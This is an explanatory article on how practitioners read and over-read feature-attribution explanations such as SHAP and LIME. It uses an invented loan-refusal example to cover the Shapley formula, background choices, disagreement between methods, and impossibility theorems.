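# How practitioners interpret and over-read feature-attribution explanations of machine learning models

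## Feature attributions and the people who read them

A feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output by giving each input a number for its share in that output. Banks and insurers use attributions to account for automated decisions, doctors use them to examine diagnostic models, and data scientists use them to look for faults in models they are building. The result usually fits in a small bar chart that looks easy to read, and people often conclude more from it than the method can support.

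### One loan decision

Suppose a bank wants to automate part of its lending. It collects records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm then adjusts the settings of a mathematical function until its outputs match the known results fairly well, and the finished function is the trained model. Each input variable, such as income, is a feature. When a new applicant arrives, the bank enters her features and the model returns a prediction, which is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely she is to repay. The bank approves anyone who scores 0.50 or more.

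The applicant in this invented example scores 0.42, and the bank turns her down. Earlier applicants scored 0.60 on average. An attribution method splits the difference, −0.18, among her six features, and the loan officer sees a chart like this one, in which each square stands for 0.01:

| Feature | Her value | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
|---|---|---:|:---|
| Late payments in two years | 3 | −0.13 ■■■■■■■■■■■■■ | |
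| Share of credit limit in use | 85% | −0.11 ■■■■■■■■■■■ | |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | −0.05 ■■■■■ | |
| Income | £41,000 | | ■■■■■■ +0.06 |
| Years in current job | 9 | | ■■■■ +0.04 |
| Loan amount | £6,000 | | ■ +0.01 |

The bars add up to −0.18, exactly the gap between her score and the average. This is characteristic of SHAP, which divides the gap among the features using the Shapley formula from game theory. The main alternative, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs near one case and reports the linear model's weights.

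Many people call any chart of this kind "feature importance", but *CoAX* (2026), a study of how users interpret attributions, reserves that name for a version that keeps only the scores supporting the model's prediction and sets the rest to zero. For a refusal, that version would show the applicant the three features that counted against her, but not that her income and job history counted in her favour.

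### Other ways to explain the same model

The chart is a local explanation, because it covers one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many cases, for instance by ranking features by their average influence across all applicants. The two can disagree and both be correct. Late payments top this applicant's chart, but if most applicants have none, income could easily come first in the global ranking.

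Both local and global attributions come from a separate procedure that someone runs on a model after training. This is usually called post-hoc explanation. The bank could avoid the need for it by using a model simple enough to read directly, such as a paper scorecard that starts at 60 points, subtracts 8 for each late payment and adds 5 for a long-standing job. The scorecard is the whole model, so an officer can read exactly how it produces a score. In *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer such interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but they point out that there is no known recipe for building, for example, a large language model that way.

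Financial firms often use models more opaque than a scorecard. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of all reported uses. A gradient boosting model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, which is too many for a loan officer to read.

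Experiments compare attributions with two other kinds of post-hoc explanation. One is the counterfactual explanation, which describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. For this applicant, it might be that she would have scored 0.51 and got the loan if she had been using 45% of her credit limit instead of 85%.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how one case's prediction changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. The officer could draw one for credit use by varying it from 0% to 100%, keeping the applicant's income, late payments and other features fixed, and plotting her score at each point.

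Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, gave lay participants all three kinds of explanation for a decision much like this one. They trained a small neural network on real records of home-equity credit lines, using the six most informative of the 23 features, and presented the task as a request for a higher credit card limit because participants would find that more familiar. The three explanations overlap less than they seem to. The bar chart ranks the features but doesn't show what the applicant would score with different values. The counterfactual gives one such score but doesn't rank the features, and the ICE curve gives many scores for a single feature.

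### Three groups of readers

Data scientists, who build the models, read attributions mainly to find out what has gone wrong. If the attribution chart for the bank's model showed a long bar for something irrelevant, such as the day of the week of the application, the model's builder would suspect a fault in the training data. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the 14 practitioners interviewed described explanation as a debugging tool for developers.

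Domain experts such as loan officers, fraud analysts and doctors use models to help them make decisions, and they usually have information about a case that the model lacks. All 26 practitioners in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), more than half of them medical doctors, had used local methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. It is less clear how much detail such people want. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes clinicians as readers who need to inspect feature contributions in technical detail. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), however, experts who tried a system that recommends settings for industrial equipment skipped the attribution breakdown and went straight to the recommendation. One reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the passage explaining what the SHAP values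 meant. The developers eventually removed the raw values and rounded the rest, so that "166.8 bar" became "165 bar".

The people affected by the decision also read these explanations. The refused applicant wants to know why she was refused, and probably what she could do about it. She has no technical training and has never seen another applicant's chart, so she cannot tell whether −0.13 is a large attribution. A patient may have different needs, and *Who Are You Explaining To?* lists accessible wording that does not alarm as one of them.

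"Practitioner" covers the first two groups, people who use explanations at work to build models or make decisions with them. But the same chart can easily reach all three groups, and a data scientist usually chose its format.

### How practitioners use and check attributions

Explanation methods moved into routine company practice only recently. Of the 42 practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), one reported using explainability techniques in production, and several distrusted the tools because the output did not always make sense to them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In studies from before 2022, team members mostly improvised their explanations without guidance. Since 2023, researchers have more often found companies with set goals and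 repeatable procedures, including companies that adapt SHAP and LIME output to show each audience the features it cares about. According to the review, practitioners may still misinterpret or mistrust the results.

Explainability methods were widely used in finance by late 2024. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms that used AI applied at least one. Feature importance was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%, and more than half of the firms used three or more methods. Firms reported these figures to their regulators themselves, and a firm could report using SHAP even if it had applied it to only one model. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else.

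Adoption figures don't show whether anyone checks the explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about this directly in a survey answered by 43 people. Nine worked only with interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 70.6% worked in academia and 17.6% (about six people) in industry, so the results mostly describe researchers who use explanation methods and provide little evidence about companies.

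Of the 34 respondents, 24 (70.6%) said they had used feature attribution in a recent project (the match with the academic share is a coincidence). These 24 people named 16 different techniques, so at least eight techniques had only one user in the sample. Across all the methods in the survey, respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%) than because it had rigorous research behind it (29.4%). Half of the respondents intended their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning, and 29.4% for people with no expertise.

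The answers about checking are worse:

| Answer | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---:|
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 44.1% |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |

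A user study would be the direct way to learn what readers take from a chart, but only four respondents (11.8%) reported using one. Yet 76.5% said that the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who liked the tools may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research had found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

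Interviews inside companies cover some of what a survey of academics misses. Habiba and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, who worked in areas such as car systems, insurance and demand forecasting. The data scientists among them might use LIME or Shapley values for legal and technical readers, but they had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 found it hard to communicate with non-technical people, and seven complained that the field lacked standard approaches, so that each project started from scratch. One data scientist said, "The knowledge gap is the biggest gripe in the industry." Those who used tools such as SHAP to meet legal requirements said that people unfamiliar with the tools might still not fully understand the explanations.

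Specialists are also often dissatisfied with explanation methods. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people from industry and academia who explain language models and text classifiers. Eight used SHAP-based methods and seven used LIME. Eleven said their methods were insufficient for their goals.

Samples of 14 and 15 cannot establish how common a problem is. Interviewees can also only report difficulties they have noticed, so a data scientist who confidently misreads a SHAP chart won't mention it. To find such misreadings, researchers have to show people a chart, ask what follows from it, and compare their answers with what the method computes.

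### Scope, over-reading, faithfulness and plausibility

The standard for that comparison is the explanation's scope, which is the set of conclusions that the explanation, as constructed, supports. The refused applicant scored 0.18 below the average. By SHAP's way of dividing the gap, her late payments account for the largest part of the shortfall, and her income offset some of it. The explanation supports very little else. Xuan and colleagues point out that the method's technical properties set these limits, and that many of those properties are not visible in the explanation itself. A reader therefore cannot tell from a bar chart alone which conclusions fall outside its scope.

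Over-reading is drawing a conclusion that lies outside an explanation's scope. Xuan and colleagues describe a reader who correctly picks out the features that contributed most, then infers that a feature with a negative contribution should be increased to improve the outcome. The refused applicant might over-read her chart more sensibly, by deciding to pay down her cards because the credit-use bar is long. She may well be right, but only because of what she already knew about lending. The chart contains no score for any level of credit use other than 85%, so it doesn't support her conclusion, and she has over-read it even if the conclusion is true.

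Her loan officer could over-read the same chart by saying that the bank's model relies mostly on late payments, which is a global claim drawn from one case. A data scientist could judge the model sound because the chart's six bars look reasonable.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on the loan amount because of some quirk in the old records. A faithful chart would put loan amount at the top, and the officer would find it bizarre. The officer would find a less faithful chart with late payments at the top much more plausible.

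Checks by experts therefore measure less than they seem to. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), 37 practitioners judged whether attributions for a language model that wrote and summarised code matched their own understanding and would help them make decisions. Agreement with their understanding is good evidence that the attributions are plausible but weak evidence that they are faithful, since the model may have relied on parts of its input that no programmer would have thought of. The same limitation applies to the 44.1% in the survey who compared explanations with expert knowledge, and even more to those who skipped the check because the results were what they expected.

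Better methods would not remove the problem either. The applicant could still take a perfectly faithful chart as advice, because faithfulness means that the chart accurately reflects the model, which doesn't prevent people from over-reading it. The questions to answer are which conclusions such a chart supports, which ones people draw from it, and what brings the two closer together.

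## What an attribution score states

In the refused applicant's chart, late payments had a score of −0.13. SHAP calculated that score from other people's records as well as her own, which affects what the score means.

### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, when the amount each player adds depends on who else has already joined. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The score of feature $i$ is

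$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

- $F$ is the set of all features and $d$ is how many there are (six in the loan model).
- $S$ is a group of features that leaves out $i$. The sum runs over every such group, from the empty one to the group of all the other features. $|S|$ is the number of features in the group.
- $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from the background, such as the records of earlier applicants. With no features in the group, $v$ is the average prediction, 0.60. With all six, it is her own prediction, 0.42.
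- The square bracket is the change in that average when feature $i$ joins the group.
- The fraction is a weight. If the features join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

A SHAP value is the change in the model's output when a feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added. Six features have 720 orders and form 64 groups, which a computer can handle easily. The number of groups doubles with each extra feature, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, a tool called KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a sample of groups, and another, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact scores quickly.

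Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with these four properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every group get the same score |
| Dummy | A feature that adds nothing to any group gets 0 |
| Additivity | If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores |

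Efficiency is the most important property for reading a chart. It is why the applicant's six bars sum to exactly −0.18. But it also requires the formula to divide the whole gap among the features, including any part that no single feature produced.

### Different models with the same scores

For example, suppose a model has two features, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Each feature is 1 half the time, independently of the other. In the case being explained, both features are 1, so the model outputs 1.

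The average output is 0.25, because both features are 1 in a quarter of all cases. If only $x_1$ is known to be 1, the output depends on $x_2$ and averages 0.5, so adding $x_1$ first raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, a change of 0.25. Adding it second raises the output from 0.5 to 1, a change of 0.5. Its SHAP value is the average of these two changes, 0.375. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 0.375, and the two scores add up to 0.75, the prediction minus the average.

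Someone who sees these scores might subtract one of them and expect the model to output 0.625 with $x_1$ switched off, but it actually outputs 0.

Now compare a second model, $0.25 + 0.75(x_1-0.5) + 0.75(x_2-0.5)$, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution. It has the same average, the same prediction for this case and the same two scores:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output if both are needed | Output of the additive model |
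|:---:|:---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

Subtraction also fails for the additive model, but for a simpler reason. The score of 0.375 is the effect of moving $x_1$ from its average value, 0.5, to 1. Switching $x_1$ from 1 to 0 is twice as large a change, so the output falls by 0.75.

In the model that needs both features, knowing $x_1$ alone adds 0.25 to the average, and so does knowing $x_2$ alone. The remaining 0.25 of the gap is an interaction, which appears only when both are known. The Shapley formula splits it equally, so each feature's score is 0.25 plus 0.125, or 0.375. The chart shows the same scores for the additive model, where all of each score comes from the feature's own effect.

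The loan officer faces the same ambiguity. If he adds 0.13 back to 0.42 and concludes that the applicant would have scored 0.55 without her late payments, he is assuming something about the model that the chart doesn't show.

### What stands in for an absent feature

The function $v$ needs values for the features outside the group, and someone has to decide where they come from. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product $x_1 \times x_2$, which gives the same outputs as the model that needs both features. They compare the case (1,1) with a single reference case rather than averaging over many. The correct scores depend on the reference. With (0,0), each feature gets 0.5. With (1,0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, because only $x_2$ differs between the two cases.

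Banks can also choose the background. The applicant's chart compares her with all earlier applicants, who averaged 0.60. If the bank used only approved applicants as the background, and they averaged 0.72, her bars would add up to −0.30. Her income, which helped her in the comparison with all earlier applicants, could easily count against her in this one.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill in absent features, and tested them with fraud analysts. Some versions use a fixed reference such as zero or the mean, some sample from real records, and some pick background cases according to the model's output.

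Most of the theoretical debate concerns two ways of using real records to fill in absent features. The marginal, or interventional, method samples the absent features without regard to the known ones. The conditional, or observational, method samples them only from records that match the known features. If the features are independent, the two methods give the same scores.

They differ when features are related. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used an extreme case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Each feature equals 1 in half of the data, and both equal 1 in the case to explain.

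| Known features | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of $x_1$** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of $x_2$** | **0** | **0.25** |

The methods differ only in the row for $x_2$. Under the marginal method, knowing $x_2$ doesn't change the average output, since the model never uses it. Under the conditional method, anyone who knows $x_2$ can infer $x_1$ and hence the output, so $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

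This is consistent with the dummy property, which applies to features that add nothing to $v$. Under the conditional method, $x_2$ adds something to $v$. Shapley's proof takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't determine which $v$ to use.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal method because a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. An experimenter would find the effect of one input by setting it and leaving the others alone, and marginal sampling does this. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, agrees and calculates how far the conditional method departs from the marginal one in a linear model. Under the conditional method, an unused feature gets credit in proportion to its correlation with a used one. At a correlation of 0.6, with both features at the same standardised value, the unused feature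 gets 30% of the credit. Rozenfeld considers this a basic error because it treats correlation as causation.

The argument for the conditional method starts with the artificial records that marginal sampling creates. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses age and whether the person has a driving licence, for which marginal sampling can produce a licensed driver under 16. In the loan model, it could combine the applicant's three late payments with someone else's month-old credit history. No training record looked like that, so the model's output is a guess, but it still goes into the average. The *shapr* developers (2025), whose software package computes conditional values, warn that marginal values lead to misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on each other. Rozenfeld argues that this is a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation can reduce, whereas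 the conditional method is flawed in principle.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested one purpose for each option. For the first, they trained a simple linear model to predict loan default, using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That ranking was almost certain to do better, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the output changes when that feature is set to its average.

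In their other test, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a model to predict the response and counted how many of the 40 came near the top of each ranking. The conditional ranking placed more of them there. The model used only a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional method also gave credit to the unused ones, which is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test. They could also spread the credit without changing the background, by keeping the marginal method and training a different kind of linear model.

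Conditional attribution can give a score to a feature the model doesn't use, which can be a fault or a benefit in an audit. Suppose a bank removes a protected characteristic from its model but keeps features that correlate with it. A marginal chart accurately gives the characteristic 0, because the model doesn't take it as an input. A conditional chart can give it a substantial score, which can alert an auditor to its indirect influence. Chen and colleagues see this as a real use for conditional values, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find the correlated features.

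The case for the marginal method is stronger when a chart is supposed to explain a lender's model, because a nonzero score then at least shows that the model uses the feature. The dispute is not over. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concluded that both methods have serious problems. In February 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) called the conditional version standard. Seven months later, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reported that recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal one. A practitioner who accepts the defaults in such a tool is using the marginal method, probably without knowing that the choice is disputed.

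### How LIME works

LIME fits its linear model to the neighbourhood of one case in four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the applicant's record by changing her values at random.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies. Its coefficients are the scores.

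How fast the weight shrinks determines the width of the neighbourhood, and the width can change the answer completely. Suppose that the applicant's score depended on the loan amount like this, with her other features fixed:

| Loan amount | £2,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 | £7,000 | £10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

She asked for £6,000. A narrow neighbourhood, from £5,000 to £7,000, gives a slope of +0.010 per £1,000, so a larger loan seems to help. If all five amounts count equally, the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.016 per £1,000, so a larger loan seems to hurt. Each line is the best fit to its own neighbourhood, but someone who sees only one coefficient, without the width, can't know that another width gives the opposite sign. The slopes differ because the curve bends. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)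 states more generally that LIME's approximation is accurate only where the model's decision boundary is close to a straight line.

The standard LIME software also sorts each numeric feature into four ranges by default before fitting the line. The coefficient for income therefore describes the effect of being in a certain income range rather than the effect of an extra £1,000.

LIME's scores also vary from run to run because it generates its copies at random. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained predictions for the same 120 people several times with LIME and with KernelSHAP, which also samples at random. The LIME scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, even with 5,000 copies per explanation. Patel did not give the two methods equal computing budgets, so these figures apply to his settings and don't show which method is more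 consistent in general.

### Gradients and the problem of units

Saliency methods, which are common for images, use the gradient. This is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Calculating it for every pixel gives a map that shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to.

Sensitivity at one point can be a poor guide to what a feature contributed. If the loan model's score stopped rising with income at £40,000, the applicant's £41,000 would have a gradient of 0, even though her income had raised her score above those of people who earn less. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference case to the real one, then multiplying by the change in the feature's value between the two cases. The results for all the features add up to the difference between the model's outputs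 for those cases. Neither method suits models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

These methods measure different things, so their numbers are in different units. For the product $x_1 \times x_2$ at the case (1,1), each feature gets one of these scores:

| Method | Score of each feature | What the number measures |
|---|---:|---|
| SHAP, averaging over the data | 0.375 | Share of the gap between the prediction and the average |
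| Integrated Gradients from (0,0) | 0.5 | Share of the gap between the prediction and the output at (0,0) |
| LIME on the four yes/no cases | 0.5 to 1 | Slope of a fitted linear model (nearer 1 as the neighbourhood narrows) |
| Gradient | 1 | Rate of change at exactly (1,1) |

Even two SHAP charts may not be comparable, because their scores can be in different units. Patel's SHAP values are in units of probability, while Chen and colleagues measured loan risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of no default. A score of 0.5 is very large in probability but fairly modest in log-odds.

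In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) showed either LIME or SHAP charts to 46 people with experience in data science or machine learning, most of whom had never used such tools. Participants complained about inconsistent values and differing scales, and the researchers concluded that this made the model harder to understand.

### When methods disagree

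Different units wouldn't matter much if the methods ranked the same features highest. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated whether they do. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

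All but one of the interviewees said that raw values from different methods were not comparable. They worried about other differences, such as which features came top (21 people), whether a feature counted for or against the prediction (19) and the order of the top features (18). One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. This interviewee said that the model could be trusted given the first explanation but not the second, although both described the same model.

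Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top features of two explanations by counting how many they share and how many of those also match in rank, sign or both. The other two compare the order of any chosen set of features. The researchers then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on four datasets.

Agreement between methods depended heavily on the kind of data. One dataset came from COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, and had only seven features. The methods shared many of their top five features on this dataset, partly because two random choices of five from seven have 71% in common on average. The order of the features is more informative, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German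 credit records, which had 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is a feature. For the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches of a picture, ranked them very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

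Some of this disagreement follows from how the methods are defined. On the COMPAS and credit data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, but consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients. The first two measure sensitivity near a point, while Integrated Gradients measures a contribution relative to a reference. Data scientists who expect all three to match are mistakenly assuming that they measure the same thing.

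Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of charts that explained COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their responses, participants said the charts mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement and KernelSHAP was one of the options, they chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose the least popular method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, 7.0% of the time.

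Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in itself, for instance because it was newer or had a stronger theory behind it (33%).
- One chart matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were the right tools for data in tables (23%).

Choosing a chart for any of these reasons does not test whether it is faithful to the model. Matching intuition shows only that a chart is plausible. A good theory is a better reason, but only if it concerns the question the person wants to answer.

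Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to settle a disagreement. That figure comes from the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. These responses usefully describe how some practitioners think, but a sample of 14 can't show how common each habit is.

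### Later work on disagreement

Later researchers have tried to remove the disagreement, find its sources or make people report the choices behind it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of agreement. This spares practitioners a confusing choice. But two methods can agree and both misrepresent what the model is doing, so agreement can't replace a check on faithfulness.

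Even a single method can give different explanations for models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP values for such models. Across 93,510 comparisons, attributions differed much more between models of different types, such as tree-based and linear ones, than between models of the same type. When the training data were identical, attributions within a type correlated perfectly. Neural networks were a partial exception, because they also varied among themselves. A bank that replaces its model with an equally accurate one of another type may therefore give the same applicant the same decision but a different explanation.

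Patel found that rounding a feature can change its score. He trained a model on American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of a few age bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Yet between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, kept the same predicted class while their SHAP value for age changed by more than nearly all of the variation between repeated runs. That variation is small for SHAP, and the ranking of the features hardly moved. For LIME, the effect of rounding exceeded the variation between runs in only two of six conditions. These results are a reason to distrust small differences between scores, but not the ranking of the features.

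*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on tabular data and found that none performed best in every test, so the benchmark does not settle which method to use. Sarpong and Commey conclude that studies should report their assumptions along with their scores, and they provide a ten-item checklist for doing so. For the loan chart, the essential entries would be the method, the background and the scale of the output.

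Common research practice makes this harder. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. In their survey, 26.5% of people who use the methods named unclear parameter choices as a difficulty. The background and the neighbourhood width are both such choices.

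### What one score means

Suppose the bank calculated the applicant's chart with the marginal method, using the records of all earlier applicants. The −0.13 for late payments then means the following:

- Start with the record of a randomly chosen earlier applicant and replace its values with hers, one feature at a time and in random order. At the step that brings in her three late payments, the model's score changes by −0.13 on average.
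- The average covers every order and every earlier applicant. For some of them, that step may lower the score by much more than 0.13, leave it unchanged or even raise it.
- The unit is a point on the model's own scale from 0 to 1.
- Together with the other five scores, it adds up to the gap of −0.18.
- The number belongs to this model, this applicant and this background. A change to any of them can change it.

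Under the conditional method, −0.13 would be the average change in her expected score when someone learning her details in random order learns about her late payments. The value could be −0.13 even if the model did not use late payments. If the number were a LIME coefficient from a plain linear fit, it would be the slope for late payments in the linear model that best fits the original model's scores across a neighbourhood of a chosen width. If it were a gradient, it would be the rate at which her score changes with late payments at exactly her present values.

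## Reading a contribution as advice or as a cause

The refused applicant's chart has a bar of −0.11 for using 85% of her credit limit. People easily run together three claims about a bar like this:

- Her credit use lowered her score, compared with earlier applicants.
- The model would give her a higher score if her credit use were lower and her other features stayed the same.
- She would be more likely to repay a loan if she paid down her cards.

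SHAP calculates only the contribution described in the first claim. The bank could check how the model would respond to lower credit use by running it again with a different input. But rerunning the model can't establish whether paying down her cards would make her more likely to repay, because that is a fact about her finances. If she cleared the cards with a loan from her brother that the bank didn't know about, her score might rise while her total debt stayed the same.

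### The same contribution, opposite advice

Xuan and colleagues describe lay readers who treat contributions as advice on what to change. An invented scorecard shows why this reading fails even for a very simple model. It gives points for the number of credit accounts an applicant holds. The five possible numbers of accounts are equally common, and the average is 8 points. Because the scorecard adds up points, the SHAP value for accounts is the applicant's points for accounts minus that average.

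| Accounts held | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Points | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Contribution | −8 | +2 | +12 | +2 | −8 |
| What would raise the score | Open one | Open one | Nothing | Close one | Close one |

An applicant with one account and an applicant with five both get a contribution of −8, but the first would gain 10 points by opening an account and the second by closing one. Positive contributions are no better as a guide to what to change. Applicants with two and with four accounts both get +2, and each could still gain 10 points, the first by opening an account and the second by closing one.

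A chart usually shows the applicant's value next to the contribution, so a reader might draw on knowledge of lending to guess that five accounts are too many and one is too few. But suppose another lender's card gives 10, 0, 30, 30 and 20 points for one to five accounts. The average is now 18, so an applicant with one account again gets −8, but opening a second account would lower her score by 10 points. Her value and contribution are the same on both cards, yet opening one more account has the opposite effect.

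*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* makes the same point with a formula. The model outputs $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with $x=1$ gets the highest possible output, 2, and a contribution of +2. Any change to $x$ would lower her output, but she can see that her value is above average and her contribution is positive, so she might try to raise $x$ further.

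Contributions are still unreliable advice when a refused applicant is compared with someone the bank approved, even though they then describe the distance to a result she wants. In the previous section's model, which outputs 1 only if two features are both 1, suppose the approved person has both and the refused applicant has neither. Her output is 1 lower, so each feature gets −0.5, but if she fixes only one of them, her output is still 0. The Shapley formula averages the effects of several changes, and changing one input on its own is only one of them, so the average can differ from that effect in size and in sign.

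### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves from four premises that no better way of reading the scores can fix this in general.

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is the efficiency property of SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. LIME and the plain gradient are not complete, so the theorems don't cover them, but that is no evidence that they are reliable.
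2. The model comes from a moderately rich class, in which a model can change its behaviour in one region and keep it the same in another. Neural networks easily qualify.
3. The question is about the model's behaviour near the case, such as whether raising a feature by up to a certain amount would raise or lower the output. The background extends beyond that range.
4. The reader knows the case, the background and the scores, but not the model. She may use any rule she likes to turn the scores into an answer.

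Such a rule has two success rates: how often it answers "up" when the output would go up, and how often it answers "down" when the output would go down. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst value of each rate over all the models in the class. A reader who ignores the chart and tosses a fair coin gets 50% on both, and one who ignores it and answers "up" nine times out of ten gets 90% and 10%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who guesses this way, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total.

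The two scorecards show why. Near one account, the first card rises and the second falls. Farther away, the points on each card are set so that the average is 8 points above the applicant's own. Completeness ties the attribution scores to that average. Someone building a counterexample can therefore choose the model's behaviour near the case first, then adjust the model elsewhere until the contribution reaches any chosen number.

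The theorem covers several common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision. Another is looking for spurious features, which are inputs the model relies on even though they have no real bearing on the outcome.

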